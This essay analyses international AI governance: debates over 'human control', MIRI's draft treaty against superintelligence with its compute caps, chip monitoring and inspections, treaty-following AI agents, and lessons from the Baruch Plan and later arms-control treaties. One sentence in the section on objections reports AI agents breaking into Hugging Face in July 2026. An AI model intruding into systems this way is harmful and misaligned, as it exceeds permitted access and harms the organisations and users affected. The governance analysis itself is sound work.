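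Governments have argued for years about the term "human control", even though it sounds hard to oppose. More than 70 states supported it or a similar term at the Geneva weapons talks in March 2026, according to the Lieber Institute. The American delegation rejected it and proposed "good faith human judgement and care". Varella (2025), in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, describes an earlier round in which Russia wanted each state to choose its own forms of control. France and Germany thought people could exercise much of the control in advance, for example when they program the weapon or define its mission, while Human Rights Watch wanted people to exercise it at the moment of attack. South Africa wanted to separate the person who operates the weapon from the one who authorises its use.

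None of these positions specifies which humans should be in control. A system that perfectly obeys a dictator or the head of a company is under human control. In WAM's *UN calls on countries hosting AI technologies, supply chains to work together* (2026), Türk complains that "a handful of men has almost unlimited power over AI". A charter that required only human control could confirm that power.

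A ban on catastrophes also ranks values, because it puts survival above growth and liberty. Most traditions would accept this in the extreme case, because people must be alive to benefit from either. But drafters will usually face a less extreme choice. If a ban reduced a very small risk of disaster but delayed a cheap treatment for malaria by five years, the delay would mostly harm families in countries with malaria. Drafters make a value judgement when they decide how much risk justifies how much delay, even if they express it as a threshold. They make another when they choose which catastrophes to ban. The Global Call's statement mentions mass unemployment as a danger, but none of its sample prohibitions deals with it.

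The critic is right that none of these clauses is neutral, and no rule could be neutral in its effects. Even a ban on slavery is bad for slave owners. But a text can be fair without being neutral. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon proposed a suitable test in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). A principle is acceptable if nobody could reasonably reject it as a basis for living together, given the burdens it would place on each person and the burdens the alternatives would place on others. The slave owner's objection to a ban fails because the slave's objection to allowing slavery is so much stronger, but the malaria patient's objection might succeed.

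To be fair, drafters would then have to do more than use mild wording. They would have to state openly that the ban puts survival first, and give reasons that someone from another tradition could weigh. If the ban mainly burdened poorer countries, they would owe those countries something in return, such as early access to safe medical systems. They would have to specify who exercises "human control" and make those people answerable to someone else. The states that wrote the rule would have to obey it too. Because the drafters may still have the values wrong, later parties would need a way to revise the text.

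### When tolerance protects a censor

The opposite worry is that a charter tolerant enough for every government to sign would protect governments from their own citizens. If the charter prohibited "mass manipulation" but let each state decide how to prevent it, China could claim to comply by pointing to the requests it already requires chatbots to refuse. Coeckelbergh, who wants more room for cultural differences, warns against using them as an excuse.

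The Helsinki Final Act of 1975 is some evidence against removing every contested value from a charter. The Soviet government wanted the 35 signatories to accept Europe's post-war borders, and in return it accepted a non-binding passage on human rights. The next year, dissidents in Moscow founded a group to report on whether their government was keeping to it, and others in Eastern Europe followed. The authorities imprisoned or exiled so many of the Moscow group that it dissolved in 1982, so the passage did not protect the people who relied on it. But they could quote it as a promise from their own government, which they could not have done if Western negotiators had dropped it to avoid giving offence.

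If drafters cannot get agreement even on a passage like that, they can still prevent the charter from making things worse. Article 5 of both human-rights covenants bars a state from restricting a right it already recognises on the pretext that the covenant omits that right or protects it less. An AI charter could include a similar article and add that no party may cite the charter as grounds for punishing peaceful criticism. The article would preserve only rights a state had already accepted, and China has not ratified the covenant on civil and political rights. The added sentence would bind China if it joined the charter, so Chinese negotiators would probably ask to remove it.

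## Writing limits on AI development that can be checked

A government has wide discretion to decide whether it has met a duty to give reasons or to keep humans in control. Arms-control drafters prefer duties that an inspector can check by counting something. The fullest attempt to write such duties for AI comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that expects superintelligence to kill everyone if anyone builds it with present methods. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted fifteen articles, with a commentary on each, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They admit that governments are not ready to adopt the text and offer it as a goal to work towards.

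### The fifteen articles

Under Article I, no party may build superintelligence or let anyone on its territory build it. Article II defines superintelligence as AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". This is much narrower than the US government's new use of the word for AI in general. Nobody could safely test a system for this ability, so if a developer trains a model beyond the limits in Article IV without authorisation, the parties will presume that the developer was trying to build superintelligence.

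Article III creates a Coalition Technical Body, whose specialists would track chips and review training runs, and an Executive Council to supervise it. The Council would start with two members, the United States and China, each with a veto. MIRI's *Summary*, from May 2026, describes the text as an agreement between these two countries that others would join later. The other parties could send a representative to the division that defines restricted research and attend a review conference every three years, but they would have no vote on the Council.

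*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by the Institute's leaders, is a less exclusive version. It gives every party one vote in a general conference. A council of fifteen takes most decisions by majority, with five seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for members elected by region. The drawback, according to the commentary, is that states would have to trust such an agency more than they would a looser arrangement in which the two main powers check each other.

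Most of the articles adapt a mechanism from an earlier treaty or law, and each makes sense only if a particular assumption about the risk is true.

| Articles | Main rule | Earlier model | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | No party builds superintelligence or allows it | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | One such system anywhere would endanger everyone |
| III | A council and a technical body | The IAEA's board; US–Soviet missile treaties | The United States and China stay well ahead |
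| IV, XIII | Caps on training compute; tests of permitted models | 1974 cap on underground nuclear tests | More training compute brings more danger |
| V | Owners register chip clusters and house them at monitored sites | 1922 naval treaty; START I on nuclear missiles | Dangerous training needs many chips |
| VI | Inspectors monitor chip factories; outsiders get no AI chips | 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles; Cold War export controls | Few factories can make the chips |
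| VII | Continuous checks on what chips are doing | The IAEA's cameras and seals | Existing models are safe enough to keep running |
| VIII, IX | Limits on research | US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 | Better methods could make small computers dangerous |
| X, XI | Short-notice inspections; a procedure for disputes | Chemical Weapons Convention | Some states would cheat if they could |
| XII | Sanctions, then sabotage or air strikes | UN Charter | Superintelligence would be worse than a limited war |
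| XIV, XV | Revision and withdrawal | Non-Proliferation and chemical weapons treaties | The danger may last for decades |

Little in these articles belongs to one culture. They rely on the value of survival and do not mention democracy or social harmony, so they are thin in Walzer's sense. The preamble is harder to accept because it declares the parties alarmed that superintelligence "would lead to the deaths of all people". Scher and colleagues point out that a government might want a halt for other reasons, such as mass unemployment or terrorists gaining new weapons. That government could agree to all fifteen articles and still refuse to endorse the Institute's forecast. Negotiators could cut the forecast from the preamble without changing any duty.

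### The thresholds in numbers

The drafters would have preferred to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. They limit training compute instead:

- Below 10²² operations, a developer needs no permission.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, it must submit its code and data and use only approved techniques. Inspectors from both the United States and China, physically present at the site, must approve the run in writing.
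- Above 10²⁴, training is banned. For further training of a model that existed before the agreement, the ban starts at 10²³.

These limits are well below the frontier. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, so its developer could not have trained it under the agreement. The drafters set the limits low to leave a margin for better training methods.

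Article V also requires anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, AI chips made by the American company Nvidia, to keep their chips at a registered and monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few private individuals.

The limit on cluster size helps enforce the limits on training. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 16 of them doing useful work 40 per cent of the time perform 16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4, or 6.4 × 10¹⁵, operations a second. They would reach 10²² operations in about 18 days and 10²⁴ in about five years. Scher and colleagues get seven days and two years, because they assume 50 per cent use and a less precise number format that doubles the chip's speed. On either estimate, the owner of an unregistered cluster could soon reach the range that needs approval but would need years to complete a banned run. On Scher and colleagues'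 assumptions, a data centre with 100,000 of these chips would pass the threshold for the ban in under three hours.

An earlier draft, Miotti's (2023) *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence*, uses the same upper figure. It bans systems above 10²⁴ operations and requires safeguards above 10²¹, a total that 16 H100s would reach in less than two days. The largest difference is that Miotti would prohibit possessing and using systems above the cap as well as developing them, so OpenAI would have had to switch off GPT-4, which took more than 10²⁵ operations to train. His text is also much shorter. States would report their own chips, and the treaty would enter into force after only two ratifications. That would be quick, but states would only promise to negotiate an inspection agency later, which leaves the hardest question, who inspects whom,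 unresolved.

### Why the numbers age

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed has fallen by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take about 3 × 10²³ next year and 10²² in a little over four years, when a developer could train it on 16 chips in under three weeks.

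To keep pace, the agency would also have to lower the hardware limit, from 16 chips to about five after one year, two after two years, and a fifth of a chip after four, roughly the power of a good home computer. Progress can also come in jumps. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone saved about two years' worth of computing.

Treaty drafters usually put figures like these in an annex, which a technical body can change without sending the whole treaty back for ratification. The Institute's draft puts them in the main text to make the treaty concrete, but lets the Technical Body propose new ones. If delay would be dangerous, its director-general can change a threshold at once. The change lapses after thirty days unless the United States and China both approve it. This is fast enough for AI, but an Indian company's training run could become illegal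 overnight under a threshold India had no vote on. Miotti would have all the parties review the cap every year in Geneva, which would be fairer but slower.

No annex can help with machines as small as home computers, because no agency could inspect them all, and the drafters say it would be wrong to try. This is their reason for Article VIII, which restricts research on better ways of training general-purpose models, training methods that work outside monitored sites, and faster or more efficient AI chips. The agency would sort such work into research that governments must monitor and research they must forbid. Work on a single application, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted as long as it did not advance general abilities.

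The ban on assisting forbidden research is probably the clause that most people would find hardest to accept. Parties may not fund, publish or even teach such research, so a university lecturer could break the law by explaining a new algorithm. The precedent is US domestic law, which treats information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment someone thinks of it. The US Supreme Court has never ruled on whether that is constitutional. The UN covenant on economic and social rights, which China has ratified, commits governments to respect "the freedom indispensable for scientific research". Scher and colleagues call research bans "normally a bad idea" and defend this one only as necessary.

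### Checking compliance

The first step in checking a limit is to count chips. Few companies make advanced AI chips, so their sales records show who bought most of the chips. Governments would also require owners to declare any cluster above the limit. Inspectors would then visit the sites, count the chips and install cameras. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) judged that inspectors could start on this immediately, whereas most other methods needed years of research.

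Counts are much more reliable for large sites. Satellites can spot a data centre with more than 10,000 H100s by its size, power lines and heat. Scher and colleagues expect governments to find sites of that size on the first day and those with over 1,000 chips within ten days, but they allow two years for the smallest clusters. Article V of their draft gives governments only 120 days to register every cluster, so a government that took the full two years would be in breach. Scher and colleagues also estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, so the first count there would begin with many chips unaccounted for.

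Inspectors also need to know what the chips are doing. A data centre could keep a record of every job it runs. Inspectors would rerun a sample of these jobs on a computer that both sides trust, and check that the recorded work accounts for all the chips' working time. Meters on power use and network traffic would give them a separate check. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six sources of evidence: security features inside the chip, two kinds of device attached to it, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They think states could eventually put all six in place, so that the system would still work if one failed.

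The technical methods are not ready. Baker and colleagues expect that determined states could defeat the hardware until it has been researched and tested much more. Their working paper, which had not been peer reviewed, covers the use of thousands of chips for months at a time, so it offers little reassurance about clusters of 16. The Institute's drafters relied on an estimate that it would take two to five years of work to develop chips that inspectors could monitor securely from a distance. In November 2025, they knew of no significant progress since that estimate was made the year before. Until such chips exist, inspectors would have to stay on site, and owners would have to switch off any chips whose use the inspectors could not verify.

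Checking compliance through whistleblowers and interviews needs no new technology. The draft would cancel any contract that stops an employee from reporting a violation, and would require parties to offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. The drafters estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for officials to interview many of them. It is unclear how well this would work, because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Asylum is also of little use to someone who cannot leave the country.

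Article X lets inspectors visit a suspected site at 24 hours' notice, but the Council must approve each visit by consensus. As long as the Council consists of the United States and China, either could veto an inspection of its own territory. The version on the book's website requires a simple majority instead. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the drafters say they followed, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's council votes to stop it. Article X's approval rule would have to change before either power could trust the other's compliance.

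### Who keeps what, and who sees what

By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models using more than 10²⁴ operations each. Under the Institute's draft, their owners could keep running them, but nobody else could train an equivalent model. American and Chinese companies own most of the best ones, so the draft would preserve their lead, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty preserved the lead of the nuclear powers. Miotti's ban on possession would treat latecomers more fairly, but it would take useful systems away from millions of people.

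The draft would also preserve these models' cultural leanings, such as the Western one that Tao and colleagues found in OpenAI's models. A government that wanted different leanings could retrain a published model. Training usually takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word). A developer could therefore train a model of 70 billion parameters on about 24 billion tokens before reaching 10²² operations, and many languages have less text than that online. This means a developer could make a Khmer version without permission, but not a new model of the same quality that Cambodians had designed from the start, and the halt could last for decades.

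The halt would deny people the benefits of better models without consulting them. The Technical Body could exempt medical and other safe projects, even those above the ban's threshold, but the United States or China could veto an exemption. Both countries would have to agree to lift the halt. The drafters suggest several conditions for lifting it, including years of success in making AI systems reliably do what people intend, and broad agreement among experts that the methods work. A country with many malaria patients might prefer easier conditions, but the draft gives it no say.

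Suppose a group of Brazilian hospitals wanted to train a model on patient records, using 10²³ operations. Unless the project were exempt, it would have to give the Technical Body supervised access to the code and all the data, and American and Chinese inspectors could refuse permission. The inspectors could not take any data away, and the drafters want strict controls on access to health records. But the Technical Body would pass everything it learned to the American and Chinese governments, and Brazil would have no equivalent right to information about their training runs. In the version on the book's website, the agency would keep such information to itself unless it found a violation.

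By the earlier test, a standard is fair if the states that set it must also meet it, as judged by someone they do not control. The draft passes this test between the United States and China, which would judge each other, at least when neither used its veto. It fails for every other party, because those states would need American and Chinese inspectors to approve their larger training runs but would have no such say over runs in the United States or China. They could request a short-notice inspection in either country, but either power could veto it.

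### Costs and objections

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their plan the world would give up useful AI capabilities, the United States would lose its technological lead, and industry and financial markets would lose money. They also acknowledge that inspections could leak secrets and that governments could misuse their new powers over chips and researchers. They think accepting these drawbacks is better than a race to superintelligence. The plan would reach the full agreement in stages, beginning with measures such as a joint declaration and advance notice of large training runs.

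Some critics reject compute as a measure of danger. Sara Hooker, a computer scientist then at the AI company Cohere, argued in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that people who set thresholds overestimate how well they can predict what larger models will do. The drafters agree that nobody can predict this, but see it as a reason to set the limit low. A low limit makes sense if a mistake could kill everyone, but it gives up too much if the worst likely outcome is a serious but recoverable accident.

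Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, dispute that premise in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread slowly, as electricity did, and think society should prepare to withstand accidents and misuse. They argue that attempts to stop AI from spreading are hard to enforce and concentrate power. Scher and colleagues reply that attackers may get dangerous tools, possibly including biological weapons, before anyone can build defences. On concentrated power, they argue that without an agreement, one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. But that argument assumes someone is about to build one, and if nobody is, the agreement would create the surveillance without preventing anything worse.

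Experts disagree about the premise. In a 2023 survey the drafters cite, 38 per cent of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction if AI came to outperform humans at every task. That share is alarming, though most respondents gave lower odds.

The assumption that existing models are safe to run has also weakened. In August 2025, the drafters judged that the models available then did not obviously seem able to do much to advance superintelligence. Models have improved considerably since, and an agreement aimed mainly at training would not have stopped the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, because they had already been trained. The drafters warned that if governments waited too long, they would also have to control how people use models, with more intrusive checks.

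States would object most to Article XII. It allows any party, as a last resort, to sabotage or bomb facilities in a country where there is credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence or is about to try, even if that country never joined the treaty. Article II presumes that an unauthorised training run above the limits is such an attempt. Other parties promise not to retaliate, and the Council reviews each attack. The drafters rely on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, but that right applies "if an armed attack occurs", and lawyers have long disagreed about whether a state may strike first. A treaty also cannot remove the legal protection of a country that hasn't joined unless that country consents. The drafters acknowledge that most arms-control treaties leave such threats unstated and that they could have done the same, but say they included this one because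 a clear threat deters better.

### AI agents that follow treaties

Another proposal would build compliance into the AI systems themselves. *Treaty-Following AI*, a paper published by the Institute for Law & AI, suggests that states deploy agents that follow instructions unless doing so would breach a particular treaty. Such an agent would refuse a ministry's order to attack another country's power grid if the treaty forbade it. States might then need less intrusive monitoring of one another, because they could trust the agents to refuse.

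The proposal covers only agents that states deploy and leaves private companies' agents for later, although companies build nearly all agents. It also depends on technology that may not exist. Scher and Thiergart thought that, with a few years' work, developers could probably make the models of 2024 refuse to break international agreements, but that this might be extremely difficult with more capable models. If developers could reliably make a powerful system obey a treaty, they would have solved much of the problem that the Institute's draft is meant to allow more time for. A rival government would also have to confirm that the agents in use were the ones it had been shown, which again requires inspections.

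Even an obedient agent has to interpret the treaty. Suppose a health ministry asks its agent to improve the training of a general medical assistant. Under the Institute's draft, this is restricted research if it would "significantly increase model capabilities toward superintelligent performance", and permitted if it only serves medicine. An agent trained in California and one trained in Hangzhou might disagree about "significantly". A single agent might even contradict itself when asked in another language, since researchers have found that models' moral choices vary with language. The company that trained the agent would in effect have chosen the interpretation, without authority from any state.

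*Treaty-Following AI* considers two solutions. The first is for agents to apply the Vienna Convention's general rules, which give a treaty's words their ordinary meaning in context and in light of the treaty's purpose, but human lawyers often reach different answers under the same rules. The second is for states to write special rules of interpretation into the treaty and set up an arbitral body to settle disputes. An agent could then stop in doubtful cases and wait for a ruling, which seems safer because the parties would know whose reading counted. In the Institute's draft, however, a division of the Technical Body interprets the research limits, and the United States and China can each veto the Technical Body's decisions. Agents in every other country would therefore follow the treaty as those two governments understood it.

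## What states gave up in earlier treaties, and why

Scher and colleagues warn that the precedents behind the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft show that states can adopt such measures, but not that the measures would work for AI. To judge whether they would, a drafter needs to know what power states gave up in each case, what they got in return, who could verify compliance, and whether the treaty held. Most of the evidence is nuclear. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts over a dozen nuclear agreements with verification, but only two major ones on other weapons since the Second World War, one covering chemical arms and the other conventional forces in Europe, which the parties have abandoned.

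### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States had the world's only atomic bombs and offered, on conditions, to give them up. Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, who had run a public power authority, had worked out a plan with experts including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. They thought inspection alone would fail, because most steps towards a nuclear power station are also steps towards a bomb. So they wanted an international authority to own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant. Cheating would be easier to spot, since any such plant in other hands would be illegal. The authority would also spread its plants among many countries, so that none would have a decisive lead if the plan collapsed.

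President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal to the UN's new Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch kept the Acheson–Lilienthal report's plan for international control of dangerous work but left more of the mining and refining to private companies, according to Zaidi and Dafoe's *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021). The report had relied on openness and cooperation instead of immediate punishment, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. Baruch's main addition was punishment for breaking the agreement. In his speech of 14 June 1946, reprinted in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he said that no permanent member of the Security Council should be able to veto the penalties. He argued that a state that seized one of the international authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, which left little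 time for debate.

The United States would stop making bombs, dispose of its stock and hand over its full knowledge only once the control system was working, but a survey of uranium deposits, including Soviet ones, would come near the start. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, pointed out that the Soviet government had only two things to bargain with, its uranium and the secret of how far its research had got. The United States was asking the Soviets to reveal both before it decided whether to continue.

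On 19 June the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months. Each government would punish its own offenders, committees would work out how to share science and check compliance, and the veto would stay. The United States would have had to disarm before anyone could tell whether the Soviet Union was building a bomb.

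That autumn, a committee of scientists reported that it had found no technical reason why control could not work, according to *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the US Congress (Wu, 1972). The Soviet member called the information behind this conclusion "limited and incomplete", since most of it came from the Americans. The two sides had hardly moved politically. In December, Time's *The Inflexibles* reported that Britain, Canada and the Netherlands were unhappy with American rigidity, and that only Australia and Brazil still supported Baruch's demand for an immediate decision.

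On 30 December 1946, the Commission adopted a report based on Baruch's plan, including the ban on vetoes. The vote was ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a New York Herald Tribune story in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. Nine of the ten states in favour had no atomic bombs to give up. Zaidi and Dafoe place this vote in the Security Council, but it happened in the Commission, where no state had a veto. The report then went to the Council, where the Soviet Union used its veto in 1948. The General Assembly endorsed the majority's plan that November by 40 votes to 6, but the endorsement had no legal effect. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949, and ten years later the world had more than 10,000 nuclear weapons.

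### Why the Baruch Plan failed

Some researchers blame the plan's failure on its unfairness. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites work by Boudreaux and colleagues, who think the Soviet government saw the plan as an attempt to make the American lead permanent. They warn that rivals will also see an AI agreement of that kind as unfair. Soviet diplomats made a similar objection at the time, describing the proposed authority as a trust that the United States would dominate through its dependable voting majority, according to a New Zealand parliamentary paper held by the National Library of New Zealand. The Assembly vote of 40 to 6 suggests that they were right about the majority.

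But a fairer plan might also have failed, because Stalin wanted a bomb. The historians whom Zaidi and Dafoe cite think he had committed himself to building one by August 1945 and would not have allowed foreign inspectors into the country. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up the bomb. Soviet documents discussed in Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the negotiations closely. But the introduction to a collection of these documents, University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, notes that the two did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable.

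Many American officials did not want one either, because they expected to keep their monopoly for years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the project that built the bomb, thought Soviet industry was too backward and Soviet uranium too poor for a quick success. A government that expects to stay ahead has little reason to give up its lead in return for a promise. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by mid-1946 both governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda.

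The veto probably mattered less than the attention it received suggests. Delegates were already privately calling Baruch's clause "unrealistic" on the day of his speech, according to Time's *Faces to the Sun*. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann also thought it was unnecessary, because if a great power broke the agreement, the others would have to decide whether to go to war, whatever the voting rule. By making the clause a point of principle, Baruch gave the Soviet government an easy reason to refuse. Dropping it would have removed that reason, but it would not have made Stalin want an agreement.

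In October 1949, a committee of six powers reported that the majority put world security first while the Soviet Union put its own sovereignty first, according to an American chronology in the archive of the rights group ICAAD. That description suited the majority, whose plan would have let the United States keep its atomic bombs until the final stage.

Zaidi and Dafoe think the Baruch Plan had more than enough reasons to fail, and that better policymaking would not have saved it. The most useful reason for a drafter is the order of the steps, because it would have been a problem even between sincere governments. If the Soviet Union accepted inspection first, it would reveal its secrets while the United States could still walk away. If the United States disarmed first, the Soviet Union could keep working on a bomb in secret. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the United States would also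 have revealed targets for its bombers.

### Five treaties that took effect

| Treaty | What states gave up | What they got | Who checks | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Nuclear weapons, for all but five parties | The same promise from neighbours; civilian nuclear technology | IAEA inspectors | Mostly, though North Korea left and built a bomb |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Germ weapons | The same promise from others | Nobody | No, the Soviet Union cheated on a huge scale |
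| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, 1987 | Ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Removal of the other side's missiles | American and Soviet inspectors | Until 2019 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Chemical weapons | The same promise from others; access to trade in chemicals | International inspectors | Mostly, though Syria kept using them |
| New START, 2010 | Deployed long-range warheads above 1,550 each | A known limit on the rival's forces | American and Russian inspectors, and satellites | Until 2023; it expired in 2026 |

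### The nuclear bargain

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is the most unequal of the five treaties. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China could keep their nuclear weapons because they had tested one before 1967. Every other state that joined gave up the right to have any and accepted inspections. In return, the five nuclear states promised to help with civilian nuclear power and to negotiate in good faith about disarmament.

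Nearly every state eventually accepted nuclear inspections. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, argues that fear of nuclear war persuaded governments to admit inspectors they might otherwise have found too expensive or intrusive. Governments without nuclear weapons also wanted to be sure that their neighbours were not building them, and West Germany and Japan had American protection instead of their own weapons. Inspections were easier to accept because a visit to a reactor reveals little about a country's armed forces. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but they also saw that the inspectors could reassure Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb.

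In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Today nine do, including India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them and joined in 1991. It is hard to say how much the treaty limited the spread of nuclear weapons, since bombs are expensive and American allies had other reasons not to build them.

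The inspectors' worst failure was in Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, they found that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme, partly at a site they had visited regularly. They had missed it because they checked only the material Iraq declared. In 1997 the agency introduced an additional agreement that lets inspectors ask to see undeclared places. More than 140 states have accepted it, but it is voluntary, so a government planning to cheat can refuse.

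Critics object mainly that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty made a temporary advantage permanent. Jaswant Singh, an adviser to India's prime minister, called it "nuclear apartheid" in 1998, shortly after India tested five bombs. The world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in 1986 to roughly 12,000, but none of the five nuclear powers the treaty recognises has disarmed. The treaty originally ran for 25 years. In 1995 the other parties gave up their best means of pressing for disarmament by agreeing to extend it indefinitely, so the nuclear powers no longer had to worry that it might lapse.

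North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but did not let inspectors in until 1992. The inspectors soon found signs that it had produced more plutonium than it admitted. It announced its withdrawal in 1993, suspended it in return for talks and later a promise of oil and two reactors, and announced it again in January 2003. It tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. Finke writes that the UN does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate, although the other parties have avoided taking a formal position. Years of sanctions have not made North Korea give up its weapons.

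Ukraine had about 1,900 long-range nuclear warheads on its territory when the Soviet Union broke up. It gave them all up and joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1994, and Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders. Twenty years later, Russia seized Crimea. Ukraine had never controlled the launch codes, so it surrendered less than people often suppose. Even so, a government asked to give up a powerful technology in exchange for assurances would probably think of Ukraine.

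### Two weapons bans, one without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention was the first treaty to ban a whole class of weapons. The United States gave up little by joining, because President Nixon had already ended its programme in 1969. The country had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and Nixon's advisers saw little military use for germs. The treaty did not provide for inspections. A party that suspected another of a violation could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

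The Soviet government signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its biological weapons programme. Much of the work went on inside Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to make medicines and eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat. The American government suspected the truth but could not prove it, and most of what outsiders learned came later from defectors such as Vladimir Pasechnik, a Biopreparat director who fled to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992.

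Governments spent six years negotiating an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention. In 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that inspectors would miss cheats and expose secrets about vaccines and biological defence. Cheating is hard to detect because the same tanks can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon, and a laboratory can destroy its stock before a visit and regrow it from one vial. In 2025 President Trump told the General Assembly that his government would develop an AI system to verify the convention. That system would also have to distinguish vaccine production from weapons production.

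Chemical weapons were easier to inspect because an army needs tonnes of them. The chemical industry helped design the inspections and won rules that let a company cover equipment unrelated to the visit. Companies had a commercial reason to want their governments to join the Chemical Weapons Convention, because its members restrict trade in certain chemicals with non-members. The US Senate approved the treaty in April 1997, five days before it took effect.

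Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, governments have destroyed more than 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons. The United States finished last, in July 2023, eleven years after the final deadline. Few governments treated its delays as cheating, because it had reported them openly and they came mostly from the cost and danger of the work.

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, when the United States was threatening air strikes after a sarin attack near Damascus had killed hundreds of people. It handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals but kept or rebuilt part of its arsenal, and international investigators later found that its air force had used sarin and chlorine in 2017 and 2018. The other parties imposed a mild penalty, suspending its voting rights in 2021. Russia remains a party, although Britain holds it responsible for a nerve-agent attack in Salisbury in 2018, which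 Russia denies.

No government has ever requested one of the convention's short-notice inspections, which are the model for those in the Institute's draft. A government that did might find nothing and look foolish, or provoke a similar demand in return. If states are afraid to use their right to request inspections, that right may do little to deter violations.

### Counting missiles

The American and Soviet governments began with agreements they could check from a distance. In 1972 they limited missile launchers and missile defences, and promised not to interfere with each other's satellites. The satellites were good at detecting large objects. In 1983 the United States spotted a radar station near Krasnoyarsk that broke the limits on missile defence, and the Soviet government eventually admitted the violation and dismantled the station.

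Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991, and inspectors from each were living outside a missile factory in the other. The missiles had made a war more likely to start, especially in Europe. Both countries could give them up because each kept its main defence, which was having enough other weapons to destroy its opponent even after being attacked.

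Almost nothing of this system is left, and no treaty now limits the number of American or Russian nuclear weapons. The United States left the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002 because it wanted to build defences against smaller powers. It left the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile, which Russia denied. New START allowed each side 18 inspections a year, but these stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 over American support for Ukraine, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor.

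### Whether treaties change what states do

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that a treaty everyone obeys may have achieved very little. They measured a treaty's "depth" by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Suppose governments promise to cut a pollutant by 10 per cent when new machinery would have cut it by 9 per cent anyway. They will comply easily, but the treaty will have changed the result by only one percentage point. If they promise to cut it by half, each can gain by cheating while the others make their cuts. Downs and his colleagues concluded that deeper treaties therefore need stronger punishment for cheating, and that high compliance usually means that states chose shallow treaties.

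They were replying to Abram and Antonia Handler Chayes, American lawyers who had both served in government. In *On Compliance* (1993), the Chayeses argued that states generally intend to keep their treaties, since they agreed to them and officials find it easier to follow rules than to reopen every decision. In their view, breaches usually come from vague wording, a lack of money or staff, or the time states need to make the required changes. Sanctions are costly and governments seldom impose them, so the Chayeses preferred reporting, technical help and pressure on states to explain their breaches.

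Each account fits some of the cases. The Chayeses would expect America's late destruction of its chemical weapons, and punishment would not have sped it up. But Biopreparat had plenty of money and staff, and its managers understood the ban. An AI charter would need to handle both a poor country that cannot report incidents properly and a rich one that is hiding a training run.

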